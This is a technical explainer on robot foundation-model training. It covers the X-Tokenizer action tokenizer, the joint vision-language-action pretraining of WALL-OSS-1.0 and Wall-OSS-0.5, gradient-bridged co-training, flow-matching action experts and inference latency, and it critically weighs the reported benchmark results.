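To test the tokenizer, the team trained two otherwise identical models, one with FAST and one with the new tokenizer. The new tokenizer raised average task progress on four real-robot tasks from 29.3% to 48.1%, and progress improved on every task. Accuracy on questions about pictures rose slightly, from 75.7% to 77.5%. The action expert, not decoded tokens, generated the robots' movements in this test, so better tokens must have improved what the rest of the network learned.

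The new tokenizer changed the compression method and added the visual training at the same time, so the comparison does not show which one was responsible.

### X-Tokenizer in detail

Kang and colleagues published X-Tokenizer in June 2026. They do not say it is the Wall-OSS-0.5 tokenizer, but the two have the same basic structure, the same 26 numbers and several of the same training terms. They also separate the effects that the earlier test combined.

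X-Tokenizer summarizes up to 64 time steps as 16 vectors and describes each vector with four codes, for a total of 64 tokens, compared with 1,664 for bins. The downloadable version turns 32 steps into 32 tokens and accepts any length from 8 to 64 steps. It has a permissive open-source license.

The researchers trained it by minimizing a weighted sum of eight terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Weight |
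|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Differences between the original and decoded movement | 1.0 |
| Rotation | The angle between the original and decoded orientation | 0.2 |
| Commitment | Distance between the encoder's vector and the codebook entries | 0.25 |
| Frequency | Differences after a cosine transform, especially jitter | 0.5 |
| Smoothness | Differences in the change from one step to the next | 0.3 |
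| Alignment | A poor match between a movement and its own images and instruction | 0.5 |
| Next frame | Errors in predicting the visual features that follow | 0.2 |
| Masked codes | Errors in filling in hidden codes from the first codebook | 0.1 |

For the alignment term, a VLM with fixed weights, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, processes the camera images together with the task and the current step, such as "clear the table" and "pick up the cup". Let *h* be the encoder's vector for a movement and *u* the VLM's vector for the same moment. The loss is

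−log [ exp(*h*·*u*/κ) / Σ exp(*h*·*u*′/κ) ]

where the sum covers the VLM's vectors *u*′ for all the movements in the training batch, including the correct one, and κ controls how strongly small differences count. The loss is low when a movement matches its own images and instruction better than it matches the others. The researchers apply this both to whole chunks and to the short stretches within them.

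The idea for the masked-codes term comes from language models. The researchers hide about 15% of the first codebook's codes and train a small network to fill them in from the rest. This favors codes that occur in regular patterns, as words do in sentences. They leave out the other three codebooks because those should only correct details.

The resulting codes roughly follow this division. A few codes from the first codebook account for much of the data, while the tokenizer uses the later codebooks more evenly. In the noise test, the share of changed codes rose from 31% to 53%, far less than for FAST, and most of the changes were in the later codebooks. On the project's web page, Kang and colleagues show an example in which only one of six first-codebook codes changes. A tokenizer with a single codebook was almost as stable overall, with 55% of its codes changed, but it cannot confine the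 changes to the details.

### Accurate tokens or useful ones

The visual training makes the tokens less accurate. Kang and colleagues compared X-Tokenizer with FAST and with a plain version with the same four codebooks but without the alignment, next-frame and masked-codes terms. They trained the same kind of VLA with each tokenizer and tested it on seven real tabletop tasks, with ten attempts per task. They also tested the models on pointing to objects in pictures.

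| Tokenizer | Reconstruction error | Average task progress | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0.0145 | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Four codebooks, plain | 0.0082 | 69.1% | 79.4% |
| X-Tokenizer | 0.0169 | 77.4% | 85.9% |

Robots performed best when trained with the least accurate tokenizer and worst with the most accurate one. This is possible because the robots again got their movements from the action expert, and the tokens were only prediction targets during training. Tokens that reflect the purpose of a movement seem to train the network better than tokens that record its exact path. Nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from the alignment and next-frame terms, since adding only the masked-codes term to the plain version raises the error from 0.0082 to 0.0083.

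These results also make the large gain for Wall-OSS-0.5 easier to interpret. Here, task progress with residual vector quantization alone was about four percentage points lower than with FAST. The improvement appeared only after the researchers added the other training terms.

The evidence is thin. X-Tokenizer's lead over FAST is 4.4 points of task progress across 70 attempts, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change it considerably. The pointing test has 107 questions, so the scores correspond to about 81 correct answers with FAST and 92 with X-Tokenizer. X-Tokenizer did worse on sorting blocks by color, a repetitive task that depends on accurate placement. The researchers suggest its less accurate reconstruction could explain this.

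In a more direct test of what alignment does, the researchers gave the codebooks and decoder the VLM's vectors instead of the encoder's, so the tokenizer had to reconstruct a movement from images and text. The reconstructed movement's direction was close to the original's, with a similarity of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.99 with the encoder's vectors. The distances were less accurate, especially for inserting plugs and pressing buttons. The images came from the movement itself, so this was easier than predicting a movement in advance. Still, the results show that the codes and images share information about where the hand is going, but much less about the last few millimeters of its movement.

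### One set of codes for different robots

X-Tokenizer covers 17 families of robot arms and devices, including handheld grippers. It receives each movement along with a label for the robot. The researchers left out the label in about a fifth of the training examples so that X-Tokenizer would also work with unfamiliar robots. If a robot has no head or wheels, the software masks the corresponding numbers.

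Kang and colleagues compared separate and joint training in a simulator with five single-arm robots. They trained one model for each robot and one joint model for all five, each for the same number of steps. On the harder version of the tasks, the separate models succeeded 64.0% of the time on average and the joint model 74.4%. The joint model therefore learned something from one arm that helped with another. The tokenizer may explain only part of the improvement, since the joint model also saw more varied data and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with a different tokenizer.

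X Square Robot improved X-Tokenizer for WALL-OSS-1.0, according to 爱范儿. The article describes compact tokens that preserve information about the motion and work as a common language for single-arm, two-arm and mobile robots. The June version could already represent all three kinds of robot.

Launch coverage does not specify what the company changed, how many codebooks the new version has, how large they are or how many tokens it uses per second of movement. It also does not compare the old and new versions. The 26-number format is one obvious candidate for improvement, because it has only one number for each gripper and so cannot describe a hand with several moving fingers. Kang and colleagues listed such hands as future work, but the launch coverage does not mention them in connection with the tokenizer.

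### What tokens lose

Tokens work better for training the robot than for moving it. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* describes decoded tokens as too coarse for precise control. X-Tokenizer scales most movements to a range from −1 to 1, and its average error is about 0.017. If that range represented 60 centimeters of travel, the error would be about five millimeters. With that error, a robot could still pick up a cup but would probably fail to plug in a charger.

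This is the error when the model predicts the correct tokens, but it can also predict wrong ones. The usual training loss for tokens depends only on the probability of the correct token. With bins, for example, the loss is the same whether the model favors the neighboring bin or one half a meter away. A wrong code from the first codebook can send the hand in the wrong direction for a whole stretch of movement.

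The other problem is that generating tokens is slow, because each one normally requires another pass through the network. If a pass took 10 milliseconds, the 64 tokens of a long chunk would take 0.64 seconds, and the robot would be acting on pictures at least that old.

WALL-OSS-1.0 therefore uses its action expert to produce the final movement. The AR variant has to move the robot with decoded tokens, so tokenizer accuracy matters much more for it than for the full model.

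## Training on vision, language and action together

Once a tokenizer has turned movement into tokens, a developer can train one network on movement, text and pictures with the same method. X Square Robot included movement in the first training stage of WALL-OSS-1.0, and it argues that this works better than adding movement later.

### The usual order and the objection to it

Developers commonly start with a trained vision-language model (VLM) and then train it on robot recordings. According to the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, RT-2 and OpenVLA do this by treating actions as extra tokens that the VLM can output. Physical Intelligence's π0 instead has an action expert that uses the VLM's internal calculations.

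X Square Robot argues that this order introduces movement too late. By then, according to 爱范儿's account of the argument, the model has largely settled on its basic representation of the world, the patterns of numbers that distinguish one object or situation from another. Learning from captions rarely requires a VLM to determine whether a gripper would fit between a cup's handle and its wall, so its representation may not include that gap. According to ITBear, robot data added late mostly adapt the model to particular tasks.

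Results from the company's earlier model, Wall-OSS-0.5, suggest that "largely settled" is too strong. That model started from a finished VLM, and joint training raised its score on an internal test of locating objects in a robot's camera images from 9.0 to 30.8. Its score on RealWorld VQA, a test of general questions about photographs, fell by 15 points. Later training can therefore change a finished VLM a great deal and damage abilities it already had. That is a good reason to keep training on text and pictures while the model learns to move, but it does not show that training on movement has to come first.

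Training on all three kinds of data is also older than the launch coverage suggests. In 2022, DeepMind trained Gato without starting from a VLM. This single network learned from text, images, video games and robot movements, all converted to tokens. Google kept web images and text in RT-2's training data while the model learned to control a robot.

### π0.5 already trains jointly

π0.5, the baseline in X Square Robot's tests, does not follow the usual order in its simple form. Physical Intelligence described its recipe in the 2025 paper *π0.5*. The researchers started with PaliGemma, a VLM from Google, and trained it in two stages.

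In the first stage of training, which lasted 280,000 steps, π0.5 learned to predict the next token in a broad mixture of data. Some examples were robot movements, converted to tokens with FAST. Others were captions, questions about pictures, object locations, and written descriptions of the next step in a household task. The researchers had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing housework, the job they wanted π0.5 to do, but 97.6% of the examples in this stage came from other sources.

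The second stage of π0.5's training lasted another 80,000 steps. It added an action expert, trained by flow matching, while the rest of the network continued to predict tokens. It also narrowed the data toward household work. When π0.5 controls a robot, it first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement for that step.

The developers of WALL-OSS-1.0 and π0.5 both train a network on vision, language and action tokens together, then add an action expert. They use different tokenizers and data, and X Square Robot trains its model on more tasks that connect words with movements. A higher score for WALL-OSS-1.0 than for π0.5 cannot show that joint pretraining beats the usual order, because both models were pretrained this way.

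### One objective for three kinds of data

The first stage of WALL-OSS-1.0's training uses three kinds of data, according to 爱范儿. Vision-language data teach the model to understand text, recognize objects and reason about space. Action data teach it to predict robot movements. The third kind, which the company calls "Action VL", links the other two by training the model to describe, judge and correct movements.

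The model learns from all of them by predicting the next token. Each example has a context *x*, such as some pictures and an instruction, and a target *y* made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The loss for one example is

ℓ(*x*, *y*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁), summed over all target tokens *i*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after seeing the context and the earlier tokens. If the next word is "cup" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. The calculation is the same if the next token is a code for a short forward movement of the hand.

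The full objective adds up the average losses for the three kinds of data:

*L* = *w*₁ · ℓ(vision-language) + *w*₂ · ℓ(action) + *w*₃ · ℓ(linking)

The weights *w* depend largely on how often each kind of data appears in training. Launch coverage describes the objective in words but does not give these proportions.

Because the backbone is shared, training on captions and training on reaching for a cup adjust the same weights. If the network gets better at finding a cup's handle to grasp it, it may also get better at answering questions about handles. This is not guaranteed, because a large network could learn captions and movements almost separately. The data that link images, instructions and movements make separate learning harder, because judging whether a grasp is correct requires relating the movement to the image and the instruction.

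Wall-OSS-0.5 used an earlier version of the linking data. The team used software to make 12 million "bridge" samples from its robot recordings and combined them with 78 million samples from public vision-language datasets. In each bridge sample, the model had to answer in text, either by pointing to an object, describing how two objects were arranged, judging how far a task had progressed or saying what the robot should do next.

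The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* justifies these samples by reporting that in trial runs with too few of them, learning to predict action tokens could substantially lower the model's scores on questions about robot camera images. The bridge samples kept training the network to understand those images in words as well as to act on them. They also make the improvement from 9.0 to 30.8 in locating objects harder to interpret, because the model was trained on that skill with images from the same kind of source.

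### Four uses of one trajectory

X Square Robot takes this further in WALL-OSS-1.0 by using the same trajectory for several training tasks. For example, a robot might close its gripper too early when trying to pick up a cup, and an operator might then take over and grasp the cup. The table shows how a recording of this could serve the four purposes that 爱范儿 describes. The wording of the examples is made up.

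| Purpose | What the model receives | What it learns to output |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the movement | Pictures and "pick up the cup" | Action tokens for the operator's grasp |
| Describe it | Pictures and the tokens for that grasp | "The right gripper closes around the cup" |
| Judge it | Pictures, the instruction and the tokens for the robot's failed grasp | "Wrong: the gripper closed before reaching the cup" |
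| Correct it | Pictures, the instruction and the failed grasp | Action tokens for the operator's grasp |

Predicting and correcting have the same target here, but a correction also depends on what went wrong. For example, if a failed grasp has pushed a cup away, the robot should start by reaching farther.

The failed attempts come from the takeover data. ITBear adds that when a mistake is reversible, the system can return to the situation before it and record the robot's original attempt and the person's correction separately. These pairs are especially useful because both recordings start from nearly the same scene, so the model has to distinguish the good one from the bad one by the movement rather than by the color of the table or the position of the cup.

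Reusing a trajectory takes much less work than recording another one, but it does not add new rooms, objects or grasps, so four exercises about a cup will not teach a model to lift a teapot if it has never seen one lifted. Any benefit has to come from a better understanding of the movements already in the data, for example that lifting a cup and lifting a fork both require the gripper to close before the arm rises. Launch coverage does not compare models trained with and without the three additional uses, so their contribution is unknown.

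### Whether "native" means starting from nothing

X Square Robot probably built WALL-OSS-1.0 from a model that had already been trained, although the word "native" could suggest that it started with random weights and trained the network on movement from the first step, as DeepMind did with Gato. According to ITBear, the training design is meant to preserve the original general abilities of a "base model", which would have such abilities only if it had been trained beforehand. After stage one, WALL-OSS-1.0 scored 79.2% on the eight tests of the VLA-VLM Benchmark Suite, compared with 79.4% for the base model.

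The article does not name the base model. Wall-OSS-0.5 was built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an open VLM from Alibaba with 3 billion weights. WALL-OSS-1.0 very likely started from an existing VLM too, though not necessarily the same one. If so, "native" would mean that X Square Robot's own training included movement from its first stage, after the network had already learned about pictures and text in earlier training.

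This weakens the company's objection to the usual order, because the objection would also apply to WALL-OSS-1.0. Its base model would have formed its representation of cups before it was trained on any movement. The joint training that follows is still distinctive in its scale and variety, which may be enough to reshape that representation.

The near-equal scores of 79.2% and 79.4% suggest that the model learned to move without becoming worse at understanding pictures and text. But an average over eight tests can hide large changes in individual tests. Wall-OSS-0.5 lost 15.0 and 5.5 points on two general tests and gained 3.9, 11.0 and 21.8 on three tests closer to robot work. Its average across the five rose by 3.2 points, even though its answers to general questions about photographs had become much worse. Scores for each of the eight tests would show whether WALL-OSS-1.0 also lost general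 ability while improving on tests closer to robot work.

### How Wall-OSS-0.5 combined three losses

The predecessor's training method is the best-documented version of the company's approach. The team calls it gradient-bridged co-training. A gradient indicates how to change each weight in a network to reduce a loss, and the method is mainly about which losses get to change which weights. Unlike WALL-OSS-1.0, Wall-OSS-0.5 learned everything in a single stage. According to the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, the process works as follows:

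1. The team starts with Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and adds a second set of weights to every layer, which brings the total to over 4 billion. The original weights, called the VL Expert, handle pictures, text, action tokens and the robot's current state. The new ones, the Action Expert, handle continuous movement. This layout is known as a Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT).
2. Each training batch contains nine action examples for every example of vision-language data. The model sees the robot's state as numbers written in text. The team sometimes hides or alters these numbers so that the model does not rely on them too much.
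3. In an action example, the same second of movement appears in two forms. The VL Expert has to predict it as tokens, and the Action Expert has to recover it from a noisy version. A mask keeps the two forms from influencing each other, so the Action Expert cannot simply copy the movement from the tokens.
4. The training software calculates three losses, adds them up and uses the gradients to adjust the weights.
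5. The finished model controls a robot through the Action Expert alone.

The combined loss is

*L* = *L*(flow) + 0.01 · *L*(action tokens) + 0.01 · *L*(vision-language)

The factor of 0.01 compensates for a difference in scale. The flow-matching loss is about a hundred times smaller than the other two, so without the factor, predicting tokens would overwhelm learning to move smoothly. The three losses reach different parts of the network:

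| Loss | Changes the VL Expert | Changes the Action Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Action tokens | Yes | No |
| Vision-language | Yes | No |
| Flow matching | Yes, through the attention that connects the experts | Yes |

X Square Robot wants the model's backbone, the VL Expert, to learn about movement. Flow matching can update the backbone, but only weakly, and accounted for about 5% of its updates after the early part of training. Predicting action tokens had a much stronger effect, probably because the VLM had been trained entirely by predicting tokens.

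A strong effect is useful only if it points in a helpful direction. Let *g* be the gradient of the action-token loss with respect to the backbone's weights θ, and *h* the gradient of the flow-matching loss. After a small step of size η against *g*, the flow-matching loss is approximately

*L*(flow, θ − η*g*) ≈ *L*(flow, θ) − η(*g*·*h*)

Learning to predict tokens also reduces the flow-matching loss if *g*·*h* is positive, and increases it if *g*·*h* is negative. The team found that the two gradient directions were positively correlated, so the action tokens formed a "bridge" between the backbone and smooth control. The gradient of the vision-language loss was almost at right angles to the action gradients. In the same approximation, learning from captions and questions therefore neither helps nor harms movement, but it preserves the backbone's knowledge of language and pictures.

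### What happens without one of the losses

The team trained four versions of the model and tested them on five real-robot tasks to find out which parts of the method matter. All four started from the same VLM, with a new Action Expert, and trained for 70,000 steps. In two versions, the team blocked the flow-matching gradient from reaching the backbone (stop-gradient), in one throughout training and in the other only at first.

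| Version | Learns action tokens | Flow gradient reaches the backbone | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Stop-gradient, then co-training | Yes | Only later | 49.6% |
| Flow only | No | Yes | 36.6% |
| Stop-gradient | Yes | No | 31.9% |

Removing the action tokens lowered performance by 20.4 percentage points, which supports the idea of a bridge. Blocking the flow-matching gradient lowered it by 25.1 points, although that gradient accounts for only about 5% of the backbone's updates. Evidently, an update's size doesn't reliably indicate its importance. The small flow-matching updates may train the backbone to preserve the exact distance to the cup, which the tokens encode only roughly.

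The training losses explain only part of the pattern. With stop-gradient, the flow-matching loss fell more slowly and ended higher, so the Action Expert had not learned to generate actions well. But co-training and the flow-only version ended with similar flow-matching losses, and their performance on robots still differed by 20 points. Action tokens must improve something that average movement error does not measure, perhaps which object the robot reaches for.

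Researchers at Physical Intelligence recommended nearly the opposite. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Danny Driess and colleagues found that attaching a new action expert without protecting the VLM slowed training and harmed the transfer of the VLM's knowledge. They proposed using stop-gradient to keep the action expert's gradients from reaching the VLM. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* attributes this design to π0.5 and describes its own choice to leave the gradients unblocked as a deliberate departure.

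Both findings could be right in their own settings. The X Square Robot team's version with stop-gradient was marginally the best at answering questions about pictures, which fits the argument that blocking protects the VLM's knowledge. The test also favored methods that learn quickly, because it ran for 70,000 steps, compared with 400,000 in the main training run. The comparison is good evidence for the team's choice at this model size and training length, but it covered only five tasks and does not establish a general rule. The team notes that it has tested the gradient bridge only with a backbone of 3 billion weights.

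The team also kept the action tokens during fine-tuning, and combining them with flow matching again worked better than flow matching alone. A developer who adapts Wall-OSS-0.5 to a new job should therefore train it with both, even though the robot will use only one.

### What WALL-OSS-1.0 changes

The most visible change is that the action expert, which ITBear says again uses a Mixture-of-Transformers layout, is now added only in a second training stage. This makes WALL-OSS-1.0 closer to π0.5 than its predecessor was. It also fits poorly with the team's earlier experiment, in which training everything together from the start gave better results (57.0%) than opening the path from the action expert to the backbone later (49.6%).

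WALL-OSS-1.0 has no action expert in stage one, whereas the experiment included one throughout and only delayed its influence on the backbone. Training on tokens alone makes the first stage simpler, and a long enough second stage might make up for the late start. Launch coverage does not specify whether flow matching can change the backbone in stage two, which is what the experiment's result depended on.

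The training data also changed. The linking data now include judgments and corrections of movements, while the bridge samples of Wall-OSS-0.5 focused on objects, scenes and task progress. ITBear also mentions training tasks in which the model generates actions from past observations and demonstrations. Wall-OSS-0.5 worked from images of a single moment, which the team considered a likely weakness in long tasks. For example, a robot wiping a table may need to remember which half it has already wiped.

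### Early action data or more action data

X Square Robot presents the early arrival of action data as a main reason for the new model's abilities. The obvious alternative is that WALL-OSS-1.0 simply learned from more and better recordings. To separate the two, a developer would have to vary the timing and the amount independently. If *S*(early, *N*) is the zero-shot success rate of a model that learned from *N* hours of movement from the start, and *S*(late, *N*) is the rate for a model that got the same hours later, then

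effect of timing = *S*(early, *N*) − *S*(late, *N*)

effect of doubling the data = *S*(early, 2*N*) − *S*(early, *N*)

The comparison would be fair only if both models started from the same VLM, trained for the same number of steps and saw the same examples. The late model would also have to keep training on text and images while it learned actions. Otherwise it might do badly because it had lost its ability to recognize objects such as cups, and not because it learned actions late. Both models would also need the linking data, or the early model would have a second advantage.

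The Wall-OSS-0.5 experiments do not show whether including action data from the start helps, because all four versions included it and differed in their losses and gradients. ITBear reports that at launch, WALL-OSS-1.0 scored 52.5% higher than Wall-OSS-0.5 on one set of real-robot tests, but both models trained on action data from their first stage, so early action data cannot explain the improvement. X Square Robot changed the amount of data, the tokenizer, the training tasks and the number of stages between the two models, and any of these could have helped.

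There is better evidence that quantity matters. ITBear describes an experiment in which the company trained token-predicting models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and increased the computation more than ten-thousandfold. The error in predicting actions on data held back for testing fell roughly according to a power law:

*E*(*C*) ≈ *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is the amount of computation and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.05, for instance, ten times as much computation would reduce the error by 11%, and ten thousand times as much would reduce it by 37%. The article does not give the actual value. The largest model in the experiment had only half as many weights as Nano, the smallest WALL-OSS-1.0 variant with a published size, so applying the pattern to the full model requires some extrapolation.

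Xiaomi's scaling results suggest the same conclusion, although its training method connects words to movement differently. A VLM describes how the grippers and objects change during each short clip, such as a cup moving from the table into the sink, and the model learns to generate movements that produce that change.

Longer training with the same recipe also helped. Wall-OSS-0.5's average zero-shot task progress doubled from 25.5% after 50,000 steps to 51.1% after 400,000. On this evidence, the amount of training and data is a safer explanation for WALL-OSS-1.0's improvement than when action data was introduced. Early action data could plausibly still help, but X Square Robot could make a much stronger case by training one model in each order.

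### Learning from video instead

Some developers doubt that a VLM is the right starting point. A VLM learns mainly to produce text, whereas a model that predicts video has to learn what happens when, for example, a hand pushes a cup. Developers can then add actions to the video model to create what is often called a world-action model.

The appeal is that most of the learning needs no robot. Let *o* be the pictures so far, *c* the instruction, *o*′ the pictures to come and *a* the robot's actions. The probability of a future and the actions that lead to it can be split into two parts:

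*p*(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *c*) = *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *c*) · *p*(*a* | *o*, *o*′, *c*)

A model can learn to predict future images from any suitable video with a description, including one of a person in a kitchen. It needs recorded movements only to learn to predict actions, which is an easier problem because the model already has a picture of the hand's next position. But predicting video takes a lot of computation, and much of it goes into details that do not affect the grasp, such as reflections on the cup.

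Developers who take this approach also disagree about what to train first. Many video models learn with access to the whole clip, so they can use a later frame showing a broken cup to work out an earlier one in which it falls, but a robot has no access to later frames. LingBot-VA is such a model, fine-tuned to use only past frames. This fine-tuning relies on scarce robot data and may erode what the model learned from the web. Its successor therefore learns to work forward in time from the start, using images and videos from the web. Its developers also call this "native" pretraining, but they mean that the model learns in the same form a robot will use, not that movement data come first.

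X Square Robot compared its Wall-OSS-0.5 with π0.5 and DreamZero, a world-action model, after fine-tuning all three on the same data, about 500 demonstrations per task. Across 15 tasks, Wall-OSS-0.5 averaged 60.5% task progress, π0.5 43.0% and DreamZero 33.4%. DreamZero nearly matched π0.5 on the ten manipulation tasks (33.7% against 35.0%) but scored much lower on the five that required more reasoning, such as sorting shapes (32.7% against 58.9%). This gap is what one would expect if a VLM contributes knowledge of words and categories that a video model lacks, though the company chose and ran the tests itself.

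X Square Robot is also pursuing video prediction. It says the results of its world-action model, WALL-WM, suggest that event-based pretraining can improve both control and the prediction of future images. The Gen variant of WALL-OSS-1.0 uses related ideas, with a generative training signal that lets it learn from first-person videos.

Fysiverse-UniWAM challenges X Square Robot's approach more directly. It reportedly leads real-robot tests without large-scale pretraining on robot data, the most expensive part of that approach. The seriousness of the challenge depends on whether its developers fine-tuned it on the test tasks. If they did, the result would show that a robot can learn particular jobs well without millions of earlier recordings, but not whether it could do a job that nobody had demonstrated. If they didn't, collecting hundreds of thousands of hours of movement would be hard to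 justify.

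## Generating smooth movement in real time

X Square Robot adds the action expert to WALL-OSS-1.0 in the second training stage because tokens are too coarse and slow to control a robot directly.

### How the action expert uses the backbone

The action expert and the backbone form a Mixture-of-Transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. It represents each piece of input, such as a word or a patch of a picture, as a vector and passes these vectors through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the vectors exchange information. In a Mixture-of-Transformers, each kind of input has its own weights, but attention works across the vectors from all of the inputs.

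For piece *i* with vector *x*ᵢ, which belongs to kind *m*, a layer calculates a query, a key and a value:

*q*ᵢ = *Q*ₘ*x*ᵢ,  *k*ᵢ = *K*ₘ*x*ᵢ,  *u*ᵢ = *U*ₘ*x*ᵢ

The matrices *Q*, *K* and *U* are different for pictures and text than for movement. The layer then combines the values of all the pieces that *i* may use:

output for *i* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*u*ⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*D*)

where *D* is the length of the query and key vectors and the weights *w* add up to 1. If the query for a piece of movement closely matches the key for the picture patch with the cup's handle, the movement draws heavily on that patch, even though different weights processed the two.

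X Square Robot also separated these weights in an upgraded version of its first WALL-OSS. According to the model card for *WALL-OSS-Flow-0.1*, movement needs precise values while text and pictures need general understanding, and training on one would interfere with training on the other if they shared weights.

The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* describes the connections inside WALL-OSS-1.0's predecessor in more detail than launch coverage does for WALL-OSS-1.0. The predecessor's action expert starts with one slot of random noise for each time step in the next second. In every layer, these slots can draw on the backbone's representation of the pictures and the instruction. The expert outputs a correction to all 26 numbers in every slot at once, instead of generating them one after another as with tokens.

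The expert has to run several times for each chunk, but the backbone needs to run only once because the pictures and the instruction stay the same during the calculation. The software can store their keys and values and reuse them. An action expert can also be much smaller than its backbone. In *π0* (2024), Physical Intelligence gave its expert 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion weights.

### From noise to a movement

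The action expert learns by flow matching. Let *A* be a correct action chunk from a recording and *z* a chunk of random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two:

*x* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*z*

The number τ runs from 0 to 1. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. If τ increases steadily, *x* travels in a straight line from the noise to the movement, and its velocity is the derivative of the mixture with respect to τ:

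d*x*/dτ = *A* − *z*

The expert receives *x*, τ and the context *c*, which is the information from the backbone. It outputs a velocity *v*, and training reduces the squared difference from the correct one:

*L* = average of ‖*v*(*x*, τ, *c*) − (*A* − *z*)‖²

The average covers many recordings, noise samples and values of τ. When the robot is running, there is no recorded movement to mix in. The expert starts with fresh noise at τ = 0 and takes *n* small steps in the direction it predicts:

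new *x* = *x* + *v*(*x*, τ, *c*)/*n*

For example, suppose the action is a single number, its correct value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2. The correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. With ten steps, each one adds 0.1, so *x* moves from −0.2 to −0.1, then to 0.0, and reaches 0.8 after the tenth. Wall-OSS-0.5 normally uses ten steps. A version converted to the format used by LeRobot, a software library for robot learning, exactly reproduced the original model's ten-step results.

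### Choosing between two good movements

In that example, one big step would have worked as well as ten small ones, and a network could have just learned to output 0.8. Flow matching is more useful when there are several good movements. Suppose a bottle stands between the hand and the cup, and half the demonstrators reached around it on the left (−0.8) and half on the right (0.8). A network trained to predict the action directly with a squared error would output the average, 0, and the hand would knock over the bottle.

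A perfectly trained flow-matching expert predicts the average velocity of all the training examples that pass through the same *x* at the same τ. At the start, *x* is pure noise and says nothing about which side the demonstrator chose, so the expert heads for the average. Later, a value slightly to the left is more likely to come from a demonstration on the left, and the expert follows it in that direction. For a start at −0.2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and ten steps, the calculation gives these positions:

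| τ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.80 |

The hand goes around the left side of the bottle. If the noise started at 0.2, it would end at 0.8 and the hand would go around the right side. The random noise therefore determines which of the two good movements the robot makes, without mixing them. With a single step, the expert would stop at 0 and the hand would hit the bottle, so several steps are worth the extra time.

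### Action-space supervision

For Wall-OSS-0.5, the X Square Robot Team changed how it measures the expert's errors. The network still outputs a velocity, but the team uses it to calculate the movement that would result if the expert continued in that direction to the end:

*Â* = *x* + (1 − τ)*v*

It then compares *Â* with the recorded movement *A* instead of comparing the velocities. The team calls this action-space supervision. Because *A* = *x* + (1 − τ)(*A* − *z*), subtracting one equation from the other gives

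‖*Â* − *A*‖² = (1 − τ)² ‖*v* − (*A* − *z*)‖²

The new loss is the old one multiplied by (1 − τ)², so errors count more when there is more noise. In the example with a correct velocity of 1.0, if the expert predicts 1.2 at τ = 0.3, *x* is 0.1 and the predicted action is 0.1 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.94, which is off by 0.14. If it makes the same mistake at τ = 0.9, *x* is 0.7 and the predicted action is 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.82, which is off by 0.02. The squared error is 49 times larger in the noisier case.

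The team reasons that robot movements are smooth, so their overall shape matters more than fine detail, and the expert determines that shape while the sample is still noisy. In photographs, by contrast, fine details such as texture carry a lot of meaning. The team also follows π0 in selecting noisy samples more often during training. The formula for τ puts about 65% of the examples in the noisier half. With the additional factor, that half would account for about 91% of the loss if velocity errors were equally large at all noise levels.

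The team compared action-space supervision with the usual velocity loss by testing two models that differed only in the loss on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. The model with action-space supervision reached a success rate of 95.8% after 20,000 training steps and peaked at 96.5% after 25,000. The other model did not exceed 90.3% in 35,000 steps, and its results fluctuated more after step 20,000. The velocity loss was slightly better only early in training, at 10,000 steps.

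The lowest failure rate fell from about 9.7% to 3.5%, a large improvement for a change that adds almost no computation. But the team did not repeat the comparison on real robots, where contact and friction may make the last small corrections more important. Launch coverage does not mention whether WALL-OSS-1.0 uses the same loss.

### State and control streams

ITBear reports that in stage two, X Square Robot splits training into a "state stream" and a "control stream". The article does not define these terms, but presumably the state stream represents the situation, including the pictures, the instruction and the robot's position, while the control stream turns noise into movement.

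According to the company's announcement on 中金在线, one scene can support several learning tasks during training, which reduces repeated computation. This would fit a state stream that does not depend on the movement the expert is learning, because the software could then process a scene once and use the result for several training targets. With flow matching, for instance, training could pair the same reach for a cup with four different noise samples and values of τ.

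Let *S* be the cost of processing the scene and *C* the cost of training on one target. For *K* targets, the costs are

separate processing: *K*(*S* + *C*)

shared processing: *S* + *KC*

If processing the scene takes ten units of computation and each target takes one, four targets take 44 units separately but only 14 together, because the scene is processed once. These numbers are made up, but pictures usually take up most of the computation. As in Wall-OSS-0.5, a mask would have to hide the targets from each other.

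Like reusing a trajectory, this saves work but adds no new objects or rooms to the data. Neither launch report gives the number of targets per scene in WALL-OSS-1.0 or the amount of computation saved.

### How long a chunk takes to compute

爱范儿 reports that one calculation of WALL-OSS-1.0 takes less than 60 milliseconds. The article does not specify the graphics card, the number of cameras or the size of the pictures, all of which strongly affect the time.

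On one Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, with three cameras and ten flow-matching steps, the earlier Wall-OSS-0.5 can compute about 21 chunks a second (about 48 milliseconds each) from images of 224 by 224 pixels, and about 15 a second (about 67 milliseconds each) from images of 448 by 448. Without knowing the test conditions for WALL-OSS-1.0, one can't tell whether it is faster.

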